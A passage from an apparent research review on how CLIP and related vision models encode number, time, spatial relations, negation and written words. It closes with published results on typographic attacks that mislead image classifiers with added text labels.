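where $\hat v_{-k}$ is the average of all the difference vectors except $\Delta_k$. Leaving out $\Delta_k$ prevents a pair from agreeing with itself.

Suppose that three pairs of finger pictures have the differences (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). To score the third pair, we average the other two, which gives (1.5, 1.5), and compute

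$$\cos=\frac{2\times1.5+0\times1.5}{2\times2.12}=\frac{3}{4.24}\approx0.71$$

The other two pairs score 0.99 and 0.65, so the direction consistency is 0.78. To test for transfer, the researchers compared the average direction from one regime with the individual differences in another. In this example, the average direction for fingers is (1.67, 1). If two pictures of digits differ by (−1, 2), the cosine is only 0.08, so the finger direction is almost unrelated to the difference between the digits.

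Even unrelated vectors rarely have a cosine of exactly zero, so the researchers built a baseline by replacing the pairs under evaluation with random pairs from all the pictures for that concept. A score counted only if it was significantly above this baseline, with a stricter threshold when there were more regimes to compare. Four regimes give 16 comparisons, so each needed $p<0.05/16\approx0.003$. The fragmentation score is the share of cross-regime comparisons that fail this test, ranging from 0 if every direction transfers to 1 if none does.

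### One direction per regime

| Change | Consistent within a regime | Consistent across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
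| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

The percentages are the shares of comparisons that scored above the baseline, over all 46 models. Sonthalia and colleagues call the pattern *fragmented linearity*. A model has a consistent direction for a change within each regime, but the directions often do not carry over to other regimes. Over all concepts, 99.1% of the comparisons within regimes were above the baseline, but only 52.2% of those across regimes were. The 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with many regimes, and a plain average of the ten percentages is 67%.

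The near-perfect results within regimes are less impressive than they look. The average difference between two sets of pictures is the same no matter how you pair them, so the score will usually be positive if the average embedding of a 3 differs at all from the average embedding of a 2. With enough pictures, even a small difference is statistically significant.

Dogs, horses and old age transfer best. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that the visual cues for these stay much the same, since a sketch of a horse has the shape of a horse, and both faces and hands wrinkle with age. The digit 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue.

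### Number and cleanliness in five models

The researchers published detailed scores for five models. This table shows how many of the 12 cross-regime comparisons passed, along with two of the number scores and one of the cleanliness scores. A dash means the score was not above the baseline.

| Model | Trained with | Number: passed | Dots to spheres | Digits to fingers | Cleanliness: passed | Room to kitchen |
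|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | Class labels | 4 | 0.05 | – | 1 | – |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 6 | 0.12 | – | 5 | 0.17 |
| MAE | Images alone | 2 | 0.30 | – | 7 | 0.61 |
| CLIP | Captions | 12 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 11 | 0.19 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 12 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 11 | 0.22 |

Digits are the most revealing regime for number because the digit 3 doesn't contain three of anything, and only convention connects it to three fingers. Three dots and three spheres both fill more of the picture than two, so a direction for filled area could transfer between them without representing number. All comparisons involving digits passed in CLIP and SigLIP, none passed in DINOv3 or MAE, and only one passed in the supervised model, with a score of 0.03. Captions could explain this, because people use the same word for the digit and the quantity. If the embedding connects digits with quantities,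 the counting head is also more plausible, since its sentences mentioned both six people and the numeral 3.

These results cover only one step, so they don't show that the step from 3 to 4 has the same direction, or that CLIP can count.

CLIP's cross-regime scores for number are also low, averaging 0.19, compared with 0.31 for SigLIP. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so these scores are far from chance but also far from 1. They fall short of 1 partly because individual pairs scatter around their own average. Dividing a cross-regime score by the evaluated regime's own score roughly removes this effect and estimates the cosine between the two regimes' average directions. For dots to spheres, this gives 0.29/0.72 ≈ 0.40 in CLIP and 0.54/0.77 ≈ 0.70 in SigLIP, so even in SigLIP the two directions are about 45 degrees apart.

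Cleanliness does not fit the idea that captions produce shared directions. MAE learned only to reconstruct missing pixels, yet it scored higher than CLIP in all seven cleanliness comparisons that it passed. By the same estimate, MAE's clean-to-dirty directions for rooms and kitchens have a cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.43 in CLIP. Sonthalia and colleagues do not discuss these scores. They stress that CLIP's directions transfer almost everywhere, which describes how many comparisons pass rather than how high the scores are.

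One possible explanation is that MAE represents clutter. Messy kitchens and messy rooms both contain many small objects, which matter a lot for reconstructing pixels. Comparing images of a crowded but spotless kitchen with images of an empty one with a filthy floor would help distinguish clutter from dirt.

The difference could also come from the scale of each axis. Park and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both emphasise that cosines depend on this scale, which training may not determine. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. In MAE, the next layer could undo such a stretch, so the model would reconstruct images exactly as before. CLIP's training compares its final embeddings by their cosines, which leaves much less freedom to rescale the axes. So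 a higher cosine in MAE than in CLIP doesn't necessarily mean that MAE has the more general concept of dirt.

A failed comparison doesn't prove that a direction is missing. MAE's direction for carpets transferred to kitchens with a score of 0.38, but its direction for kitchens did not pass on carpets. The angle between the two average directions is the same both ways, so scatter must have affected at least one of the results. Scatter is more likely to affect results here because the attributes had only 30 pictures per state in each regime.

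### Stronger directions transfer better

Among the 46 models, those with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across regimes. For the step from 2 to 3, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.68, meaning that in about 84% of model pairs, the model that was more consistent within regimes was also more consistent across them. The correlation was positive for all ten concepts, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that separate directions gradually merge into more abstract ones as models improve, though they don't claim that one causes the other.

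Part of the correlation is automatic, because a model whose pairs scatter less will score higher both within and across regimes, even if the angle between its regimes stays the same. Comparing the estimated angles across all 46 models would show how much of the trend remains once this effect is removed.

The researchers also tested whether the directions are useful for classification. They took the direction from 2 to 3 in one regime, such as digits, and used it to sort pictures from another, such as fingers. A picture counts as a 3 if

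$$\big(f(x)-\hat\mu\big)\cdot\hat v>0$$

where $f(x)$ is its embedding, $\hat v$ is the direction from the first regime, and $\hat\mu$ is the average of a few embeddings from the second. This average marks the midpoint between the two classes, and it required five pictures of each, so the method still needed a little information about the new regime. Accuracy was higher in models with more consistent directions across regimes, with rank correlations of 0.77 for number, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for sunniness. The directions therefore carry usable information, even where their cosines are modest.

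### Number without captions

Within one regime, a network can represent number without training. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to decide which of two pictures has more dots. A classifier using activations from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was right 85.4% of the time when AlexNet had been trained to classify photographs, and 84.5% when its weights were random.

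Training improved accuracy when the proportion of white dots conflicted with their number. The researchers asked which of two pictures had the larger share of white dots, and chose pairs in which that picture had fewer white dots in total. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, while the trained one scored 60.6%. Training also widened the angle between the directions for number and those for proportion in all 12 architectures tested. The same happened in models that learned from images without labels and in a network trained on computer-generated patterns. But training with shuffled labels made the angle smaller than in an untrained network.

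Cho and colleagues then artificially changed the angle in trained networks. Widening it made the reading of one quantity depend less on the directions for the other but hardly changed accuracy. So a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model keeps number separate from related quantities.

In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) looked for directions along which photographs are ordered by some quantity, such as the number of people in a crowd. On one set of crowd photographs, the order along the best direction in a CLIP model had a rank correlation of 0.870 with the true counts, compared with 0.864 for a ResNet-50 trained without captions. Directions from one crowd dataset also ordered photographs in other crowd datasets, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.82. But a direction for the attractiveness of photographs had a correlation of 0.49 with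 the counts in one crowd dataset, so a moderate correlation can come from an accident of the data.

Vision models can represent how many things are in a picture without training on captions. CLIP and SigLIP seem to differ from other models in that they also connect quantities with digits.

A vision-language model may also count poorly for reasons that have little to do with its image encoder. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested such models on 10,800 synthetic images. Probes could read the number from early layers of the image encoders, and the models differed mainly in later processing, when the language model produces the answer. This evidence is correlational because the study did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

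### Dating objects

*A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) tested whether CLIP-type models encode when an object first appeared. Its dataset, TIME10k, has 10,091 Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons pictures of human-made objects, each labeled with the year the object was introduced, between 1715 and 2024.

In the simplest test, a form of zero-shot classification, the researchers wrote a sentence such as "Was built in the year 1964" for every year from 1700 to 2024 and chose the year whose sentence best matched the picture. Across 37 models, the average error ranged from 6.2 years for the best, a version of CLIP called EVA-CLIP, to 145 years for the worst. OpenAI's nine CLIP models had average errors of 6.8 to 10.6 years. The wording mattered a lot. When the text was only the number of the year, one CLIP model's average error rose from 9 years to 48.

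The averages also hide large differences between kinds of object. These are the results for the best model:

| Object | Pictures | Years covered | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,393 | 1888–2024 | 2.64 |
| Mobile phones | 4,337 | 1984–2024 | 2.65 |
| Ships | 841 | 1744–1999 | 18.12 |
| Musical instruments | 436 | 1715–2009 | 32.94 |
| Aircraft | 69 | 1893–2017 | 14.25 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 15 | 1939–2003 | 33.50 |

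Cars and phones make up 87% of the pictures. If each kind of object counted equally, the average error would be about 17 years. Car and phone designs change almost every year, and captions often name the exact model, while a violin from 1800 looks much like one from 1900.

Buildings are harder still to date. Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected pictures of 55,546 buildings from 157 countries, built between 1001 and 2024. Zero-shot CLIP's estimates of their construction dates were off by 78 years on average, and only 13% were within five years. The chat model Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years for 58% of famous buildings but only 24% of obscure ones, which suggests that it had memorised the dates of landmarks. CLIP did slightly worse on famous buildings (8%, compared with 14%), so its estimates probably rely more on general style than on recognising particular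 buildings.

A picture can also reveal when someone made it. Most of the TIME10k pictures from before the 1830s are drawings, so a model could place them early without using any information about the object. A modern colour photograph of an 18th-century flute would separate evidence of the object's age from evidence of the picture's age. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* tested the age of the picture itself, using colour photographs from five decades. Models trained with captions did clearly better on this test. The rank correlation between the photographs' order along the best direction and their true decades was 0.77 to 0.82 for three CLIP models, and 0.57 to 0.63 for four models trained without captions.

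### A curved timeline

Tekaya and colleagues then reduced the embeddings of the 325 sentences about years to three dimensions and found that they lie along a curve running from 1700 to 2024. They also reduced the embeddings to one dimension without using the dates. In CLIP, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.96 with chronological order.

To turn this curve into a tool for dating pictures, they proceeded as follows:

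1. Sort the embeddings of the sentences by year, optionally after reducing them to fewer dimensions.
2. Use 200 of them as control points for a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that follows a series of points without having to pass through each one.
3. Assign each year to the nearest point on the curve.
4. Find the point on the curve nearest to a picture's embedding and read off the year.

With 13 dimensions, the average error of a Base-size CLIP model fell from 9.5 to about 9 years, while EVA-CLIP's error hardly changed (7.7 to 7.8 years). More dimensions helped little, so most of the information about dates seems to lie in a small part of the embedding space. The years on the finished curve are in almost perfect order, but the method put the control points in order of date, so this is not independent evidence of a timeline.

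The curve consists entirely of text embeddings, so its shape mainly reflects CLIP's text encoder. The evidence that the image encoder represents time is that it places pictures near the right years.

The statistics of language may explain the curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two years appear together in text depends mostly on the time between them. They proved that, in simple word-embedding models, this pattern makes the coordinates of the years vary in slow and fast waves, so the path through the years is curved. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

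The curve that Tekaya and colleagues describe is compatible with earlier findings that language models encode time linearly, although they contrast the two. If the years lie on an arc of a circle from −60° to 60°, their height, the sine of the angle, rises steadily from −0.87 to 0.87, so a linear probe that measures height puts all the years in order. But the first and last 10° steps point in directions 110° apart, so time on this arc would fail a test of direction consistency. Karkada and colleagues show that linear probes can also read years from their curves, and do so more precisely when the probes use more of the waves.

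This also explains how age or date can have a useful direction even if each step in time isn't the same vector. Some concepts need more than one direction even to put their values in order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular features in language models, such as those for the days of the week. Because the week repeats, a straight line can't place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

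Directions derived from text do not always order images well. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, a direction fitted to the embeddings of photographs ordered the photographs by decade with a correlation of 0.79. The best direction between two text descriptions, chosen from 100 pairs, reached only 0.45.

### Historical period and the order of events

Dating an object is different from knowing which of two events came first. If a new candle and the same candle burnt down were both photographed in 2020, a timeline of years would put the two photographs in the same place. Each photograph shows a single moment, so a model can infer their order only from traces such as melted wax.

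These studies come closest to the order of events when they cover changes of physical state. Food goes from raw to cooked and fruit from unripe to ripe, so a model that recognises these states could put two pictures in chronological order. This doesn't work for clean and dirty, because a dirty kitchen may come before or after a clean one.

Researchers could test CLIP's "before and after" neuron by swapping the two halves of its pictures, so that the burnt candle comes before the new one. If the neuron responds equally strongly to both versions, it may represent two states of one object but not their order.

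## Viewpoint, spatial relations and binding

A neuron can respond to both a new candle and a burnt one without encoding which came first. Similarly, an embedding may encode "red", "cube" and "above" without encoding which object is red or which one is on top. Linking each property to the right object is called binding.

### The same concepts, arranged differently

Suppose a model describes a scene with four numbers, one each for red, blue, cube and sphere. It would describe both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" as (1, 1, 1, 1). Researchers call such a model a bag of words because it records which words apply to the scene but not which of them belong together.

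A fifth number, the count of red cubes and blue spheres minus the count of blue cubes and red spheres, can distinguish the scenes. The original scene becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) and the swapped one (1, 1, 1, 1, −2). The new number represents how colour and shape combine, not any individual colour or shape.

CLIP's training does little to reward learning this number, because a batch rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how much arrangement matters for matching images with captions. In two standard image-search tests, the researchers shuffled the words of every caption or cut every image into nine pieces and shuffled those. Most models lost little accuracy.

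### The early tests

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built ARO, a benchmark that tests whether a model matches an image to its correct caption rather than to a swapped one. About 24,000 cases swap the two sides of a relation, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Another 29,000 swap attributes between objects.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a smaller and stricter test, made by hand. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". The text score counts the examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images. The image score counts those in which it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score counts those in which it does both. An example passes the group score only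 if both correct pairs have higher similarities than both wrong ones. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings of the four pairs, so chance is 16.7%.

For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) photographed household objects in controlled positions. One set of four photographs might show a mug on, under, left of and right of the same table. They also used images from two collections, COCO and GQA, and wrote pairs of captions for them describing opposite positions.

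| Test | Chance | CLIP | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 62% | – |
| ARO, spatial relations | 50% | 56% | – |
| ARO, verbs | 50% | 61% | – |
| Winoground, text score | 25% | 30.8% | 89.5% |
| Winoground, image score | 25% | 10.5% | 88.5% |
| Winoground, group score | 16.7% | 8.0% | 85.5% |
| Controlled photographs | 25% | 31.0% | 100% |
| COCO positions | 50% | 47.4% | 97.3% |
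| GQA positions | 50% | 46.9% | 99.0% |

The Winoground image score is far below chance, but this doesn't mean that CLIP understands the captions backwards. Take these invented similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Each image matches its own caption best, so the example passes the text score. It fails the image score because image 1 has a higher similarity than image 2 for both captions. A model that often favours one image in this way will score below chance. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) instead checks whether the correct pairing has the highest total similarity. Here the correct pairs add up to 0.56 and the wrong ones to 0.54, so the model passes. This scoring reveals much more ability in existing models, but random similarities would also pass half the time.

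Kamath and colleagues also tested the image embeddings without captions. They took the embedding of "mug on table", subtracted "mug under table", added "bowl under table", and checked whether the result was closest to "bowl on table" among the four pictures of the bowl. This worked in 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP models, while the same test with colours worked in 61%. The 9% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so something must bring the result closer to a wrong picture, possibly "bowl under table", which is part of the sum.

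The training captions could explain some of this. In LAION-2B, a public training set for CLIP models, only 0.2% of captions contain a common spatial preposition. Some of those captions are ambiguous, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture.

### Newer models

SigLIP 2 does slightly better on Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a text score of 38.8% for SigLIP 2's largest version, but an image score of 17.0% and a group score of 13.3%, both still below chance.

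There has been almost no progress in distinguishing left from right. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten image encoders, including three sizes of SigLIP 2, on 118,287 COCO images. Given a query such as "a dog to the left of a sofa", the encoders ranked a correct image above one with the reverse arrangement in 51.0% to 52.7% of comparisons. For above and below, the range was 49.7% to 52.7%.

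Negation is another case where a model can represent the right concepts and still get the meaning wrong. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice questions, the model picks one of four captions, such as "This image includes a dog but not a cat". The best of five CLIP models of the same size scored 39%, and most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models did no better, nor did SigLIP or the more recent AIMV2.

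CLIP makes a systematic error that the average doesn't show. On one set of images, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something present, and 3% of the time when it named something absent. A model that treated captions as bags of words and ignored "not" would behave this way. Given a picture with a dog and no cat, it would prefer "This image does not include a dog" to the correct caption, "This image does not include a cat", because the picture shows a dog.

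Fine-tuning on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised accuracy on these questions considerably. A single vector may still be limited, because "no dog" should match nearly every picture. *SpaceVLM* (2025) therefore treats a concept as a region of the embedding space. Pictures of dogs form a compact cluster, so a similarity threshold can separate them from other pictures.

Models that generate answers also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant weaknesses in 20 vision-language models. Performance first fell and then rose as models got larger.

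### Is the binding information missing or mismatched?

All of these tests compare an image with a text, so a failure could come from either encoder or from the match between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that it comes from the match.

They used computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP picked the correct caption over the swapped one 50% to 58% of the time. They then trained linear probes on the embeddings alone. The probe for cubes, for example, predicted which of eight colours the cube was. On new scenes of simple shapes, the probes were 96% accurate for images and 100% accurate for texts.

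A probe that could read both colours in the scene, without knowing which belonged to the cube, would be right about half the time, so the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's image result is therefore clearly better than a bag of words would allow, while its text result is better by a smaller margin.

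In another experiment, the probe had to detect a single red sphere in a crowded scene of green spheres and red cubes. Detecting red and spheres separately would not help, since the other objects already include both. The probe was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images to captions stayed at chance.

The five-number example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that the image encoder writes the combination into a fifth entry and the text encoder writes it into a sixth:

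| | Vector | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image: red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0) | |
| Correct caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2) | 0.5 |
| Swapped caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −2) | 0.5 |

A probe can decode the combination from either encoder, but the two captions have the same cosine similarity to the image. A matrix that moves the sixth entry of each text embedding into the fifth position would raise the correct caption's similarity to 1 and lower the other's to 0.

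Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix and left both encoders unchanged. They started from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjusted it using images paired with correct and swapped captions. Accuracy on the simple shapes rose from 58% to 95%. The weights of the image and text probes also became more alike, with the cosine between them rising from 0.20 to 0.75.

The gains on photographs were smaller. On ARO, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. Some of the gain on relations might come from the captions alone, because the matrix could learn to give every image a low score for odd sentences like the one about grass eating a horse. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are meant to sound sensible, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%. Later methods such as *BindCLIP* (2026) are based on the same diagnosis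 and aim to extract the associations from CLIP's unchanged features.

### Why the two encoders disagree

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. For one set of generated images, these sums accounted for up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings. When the researchers replaced one object's vector with another's, the result behaved like the embedding of the edited scene.

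They then tested whether CLIP builds the vector for "red cube" by a general rule. They trained a small network to predict scene embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested it on combinations it had never seen. The predictions usually contained the right concepts, but for image embeddings they contained the right objects no more than 20% of the time. CLIP therefore seems to store many combinations separately, which would make its image and text encoders unlikely to represent new ones in the same way. The test of the linear fix did not require it to handle new combinations, so it does not show that the fix would work on them.

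This kind of binding does not require training on captions. DINOv2 was trained without them, but its embeddings also split into sums with one part per object, and probes identified the objects from these sums about as well as they did for CLIP (98% for both on the same images). With an untrained copy of CLIP's image encoder, a probe still identified objects 71% of the time, compared with 96% for the trained one.

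Researchers also dispute whether any model of this design can bind concepts. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists geometric conditions that a shared embedding space should meet. For example, two pictures of the same objects in different arrangements should have different embeddings, but those embeddings should be closer to each other than to the embeddings of pictures of other objects. The paper argues that no such space can meet all the conditions, and that the condition for spatial relations is incompatible with each of the others.

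Uselis and colleagues answer with models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to recognise the rest reliably in two-object scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones went from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. The successful models combined concepts by something like multiplication, as the fifth number in the example does. That number is colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) times shape (+1 for cube, −1 for sphere), summed over the objects. These experiments show that a model can both recognise concepts and bind them. They did not include negation or spatial relations, so the impossibility argument could still hold for those.

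### Which object is on the left

For left and right, the claim that the information survives in each embedding is only partly true. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested it by mirroring photographs. They subtracted the embedding of the mirror image from that of the original, which cancels everything the two have in common. A linear probe then had to read from the difference whether the object was on the left or the right. They also let each photograph compete with its own mirror image for a caption, and corrected for any general preference for unmirrored pictures. These are the results for four of the ten encoders on the controlled photographs by Kamath and colleagues, where chance is 50%:

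| Encoder | Matching with captions | Probe on the embedding | Calculation from the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Base | 51.0% | 77.1% | 95.1% |
| SigLIP 2, Base | 49.0% | 86.3% | 99.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest tested | 50.0% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| Convolutional CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 50.0% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

So far this agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues. The embedding contains the side, but comparing the embedding with captions doesn't recover it. To rule out a poor choice of caption, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions. Nine encoders stayed near chance, but for the convolutional model in the last row, they found a pair that was right about 68% of the time.

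The result changed when the researchers pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in quarter turns, keeping the objects upright. Using the final embedding, a probe could almost perfectly distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements, but in nine of the ten encoders it could not identify which object was in which position. The patch vectors still contained each object's position.

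The results may differ between the two kinds of picture because only one requires binding. In the controlled photographs, the mug moves and the table stays put, so it is enough to record that something small is on the left. The pasted pictures always have an object on each side, so telling them apart requires recording which object is on which side. Clutter also matters. On ordinary photographs of many kinds of scene, the probe was at chance even though the patches contained the answer.

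The calculation in the last column of the table needs no training. It multiplies each patch's match with a word by the patch's horizontal position, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and averages the results. Suppose an image has three patches that, from left to right, match "dog" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and "sofa" by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are −0.067 for the dog and 0.067 for the sofa, so the dog is on the left. On the 118,287 COCO images, adding the result of this calculation to the normal similarity raised accuracy for left and right from about 52% to between 81% and 96%, depending on the encoder. CLIP can evidently find both objects, but it loses their relative positions when it compresses the patches into one vector.

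More captions about position may not be enough to fix this. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images. Even when every caption stated a true spatial relation, the models stayed at 50% on left and right. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) found in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* that small models can learn the difference in artificial one-dimensional scenes and apply it to new pairs of objects. A greater variety of objects helped more than a greater variety of layouts. Models can therefore learn left from right with a contrastive loss, but neither study showed them doing so from natural images.

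### The text encoder's share

Some of the loss happens before any image is involved. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a probe on CLIP's text encoder would name the new relation. The captions usually had five sentences. These are the probe's scores in percentage points above chance:

| Information given to the probe | Colour | Spatial relation |
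|---|---|---|
| The vector for the whole caption | 31.2 | 7.0 |
| A count of the words in the caption | 33.2 | 37.2 |
| The vectors at the changed word | 91.7 | 93.0 |

The text encoder represents a relation at the position of the word that expresses it, but this information is mostly missing from the vector that CLIP compares with images. The long captions exaggerate the loss. With only the changed sentence as input, the score for relations was 48.7, about half the score for counting words.

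Garg and Shani also swapped the two objects in captions like "cat on mat" and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4% of the time. They take this as a sign that CLIP barely encodes which object is where, but the test can't show that, because even if CLIP encoded the order perfectly, the probe could identify the original only when one order was more plausible than the other.

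Two other studies point to the text encoder. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) got the best average results from retraining when the image encoder stayed frozen. *TIE* (2026) found that attention in the text encoder's first layer indicates which adjective belongs to which noun, but distances between the final word vectors don't show this clearly.

### Viewpoint

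A viewpoint is a relation between the camera and the scene, so similar problems could affect CLIP's "from above" neuron. *Paparazzi* (2023) compared descriptions of viewpoints with 3D objects rendered from many angles. CLIP without further training did not distinguish these descriptions from a plain query such as "a picture of a car". As with left and right, this shows that comparing captions with images doesn't recover the viewpoint, but the image embedding could still contain it.

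CLIP's embedding changes with the viewing angle. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on 144 views of each object and found that its accuracy at naming the object varied a lot from view to view. But accuracy could drop on some views just because they are unfamiliar, even if no feature represents the angle.

Comparisons with DINO models mostly measure whether features stay the same when the camera moves. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models had to recognise the parts of an object from new angles. DINOv3 did best, CLIP came behind the DINO models, and SigLIP 2 did much worse. This stability is useful, but a feature that never changed with the viewpoint could not represent the viewpoint.

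Estimating an object's pose is a better test because the answer depends on the viewing angle. *VFM-VLM* (2025) found DINOv2 geometrically more precise than CLIP on this task, though much of its comparison rests on individual examples. The result weakly suggests that training on images alone is better for representing viewpoint than training with captions.

None of these studies supports a general "from above" feature in CLIP. A feature for familiar aerial scenes would explain the neuron's top photographs just as well. Tests with rendered objects on a blank background could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train a probe to predict the camera's height from pictures of chairs, then test it on pictures of cars and teapots. If the neuron represents viewpoint in general, it should also respond to a single chair seen from above.

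## Written words and the things they name

A written word doesn't look like the thing it names, and only convention connects the two. Yet CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds both to photographs of spiders and to images of the word "spider". CLIP's training on captioned images is an obvious explanation. But captions can't explain a recent finding that the largest versions of DINOv3, which learned from images alone, also represent many written words similarly to pictures of the things they name.

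### How captions teach CLIP to read

CLIP learned to read text in images, although OpenAI did not set out to build a model that could. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing this. Reading lowers the training loss whenever a caption repeats words visible in the image. If a photo of a shop has the caption "Rossi's bakery" and the batch contains other shops, the easiest way to find the right caption is to read the sign.

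Image captions often repeat words that are visible in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector on almost two billion images from LAION-2B. About 55% of the images contained text, and 61% of those had a caption that shared at least one word with that text. Across the whole dataset, 15% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% counting near matches.

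These figures probably overstate how often captions on the web repeat the text in their images, because LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as well matched, and that model could already recognize written words. In Conceptual 12M, a dataset built without CLIP, 37% of images contained text and 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image. Lin and colleagues did not examine the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used.

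They also trained small CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B. With 12 million pairs, a transformer reached 37.0% accuracy on ImageNet if none of its training images contained text, 31.4% with a random selection, and 12.9% if all of them contained text. The models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a word drawn into an image with the same word given as text.

Text in the training images lowered accuracy substantially only when the captions repeated it. A ResNet-50 trained on three million images with text reached 19.3% when the captions repeated none of it, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%. Training puts little pressure on a model to learn what things look like if it can find the right caption by reading.

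Training on captions can explain why one feature responds to both a thing and its written name. A photo of a pizza and a photo of a menu that says "pizza" both tend to have captions containing "pizza", so training moves both image embeddings towards similar text embeddings. A feature that responds to both photos helps the model match each one to its caption.

The languages that CLIP can read fit this explanation. OpenAI filtered the captions to be mostly English. One neuron for positive words responds to "Thank you", "Merci" and "Danke". CLIP also identifies writing as Arabic or Chinese, and such writing activates the neurons for the matching region. But Goh and colleagues found no case of CLIP connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

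Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that the ability to read text in images appears abruptly after a lot of training, whereas the ability to recognise what a picture shows improves gradually from the start. The ability to match images with rendered text develops even more slowly. These models may therefore learn to recognise strings of letters before they connect them with the things they name.

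### Typographic attacks

If the same features respond to a thing and its name, writing the name on a different object should make the model misclassify that object. Goh and colleagues first tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed how CLIP classified them. They called this method a typographic attack.

To measure how often such attacks work, they wrote a piece of text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the results with a linear probe on RN50x4, the convolutional CLIP model in which they had studied most neurons. An attack succeeded if it changed the top answer to the target class:

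| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

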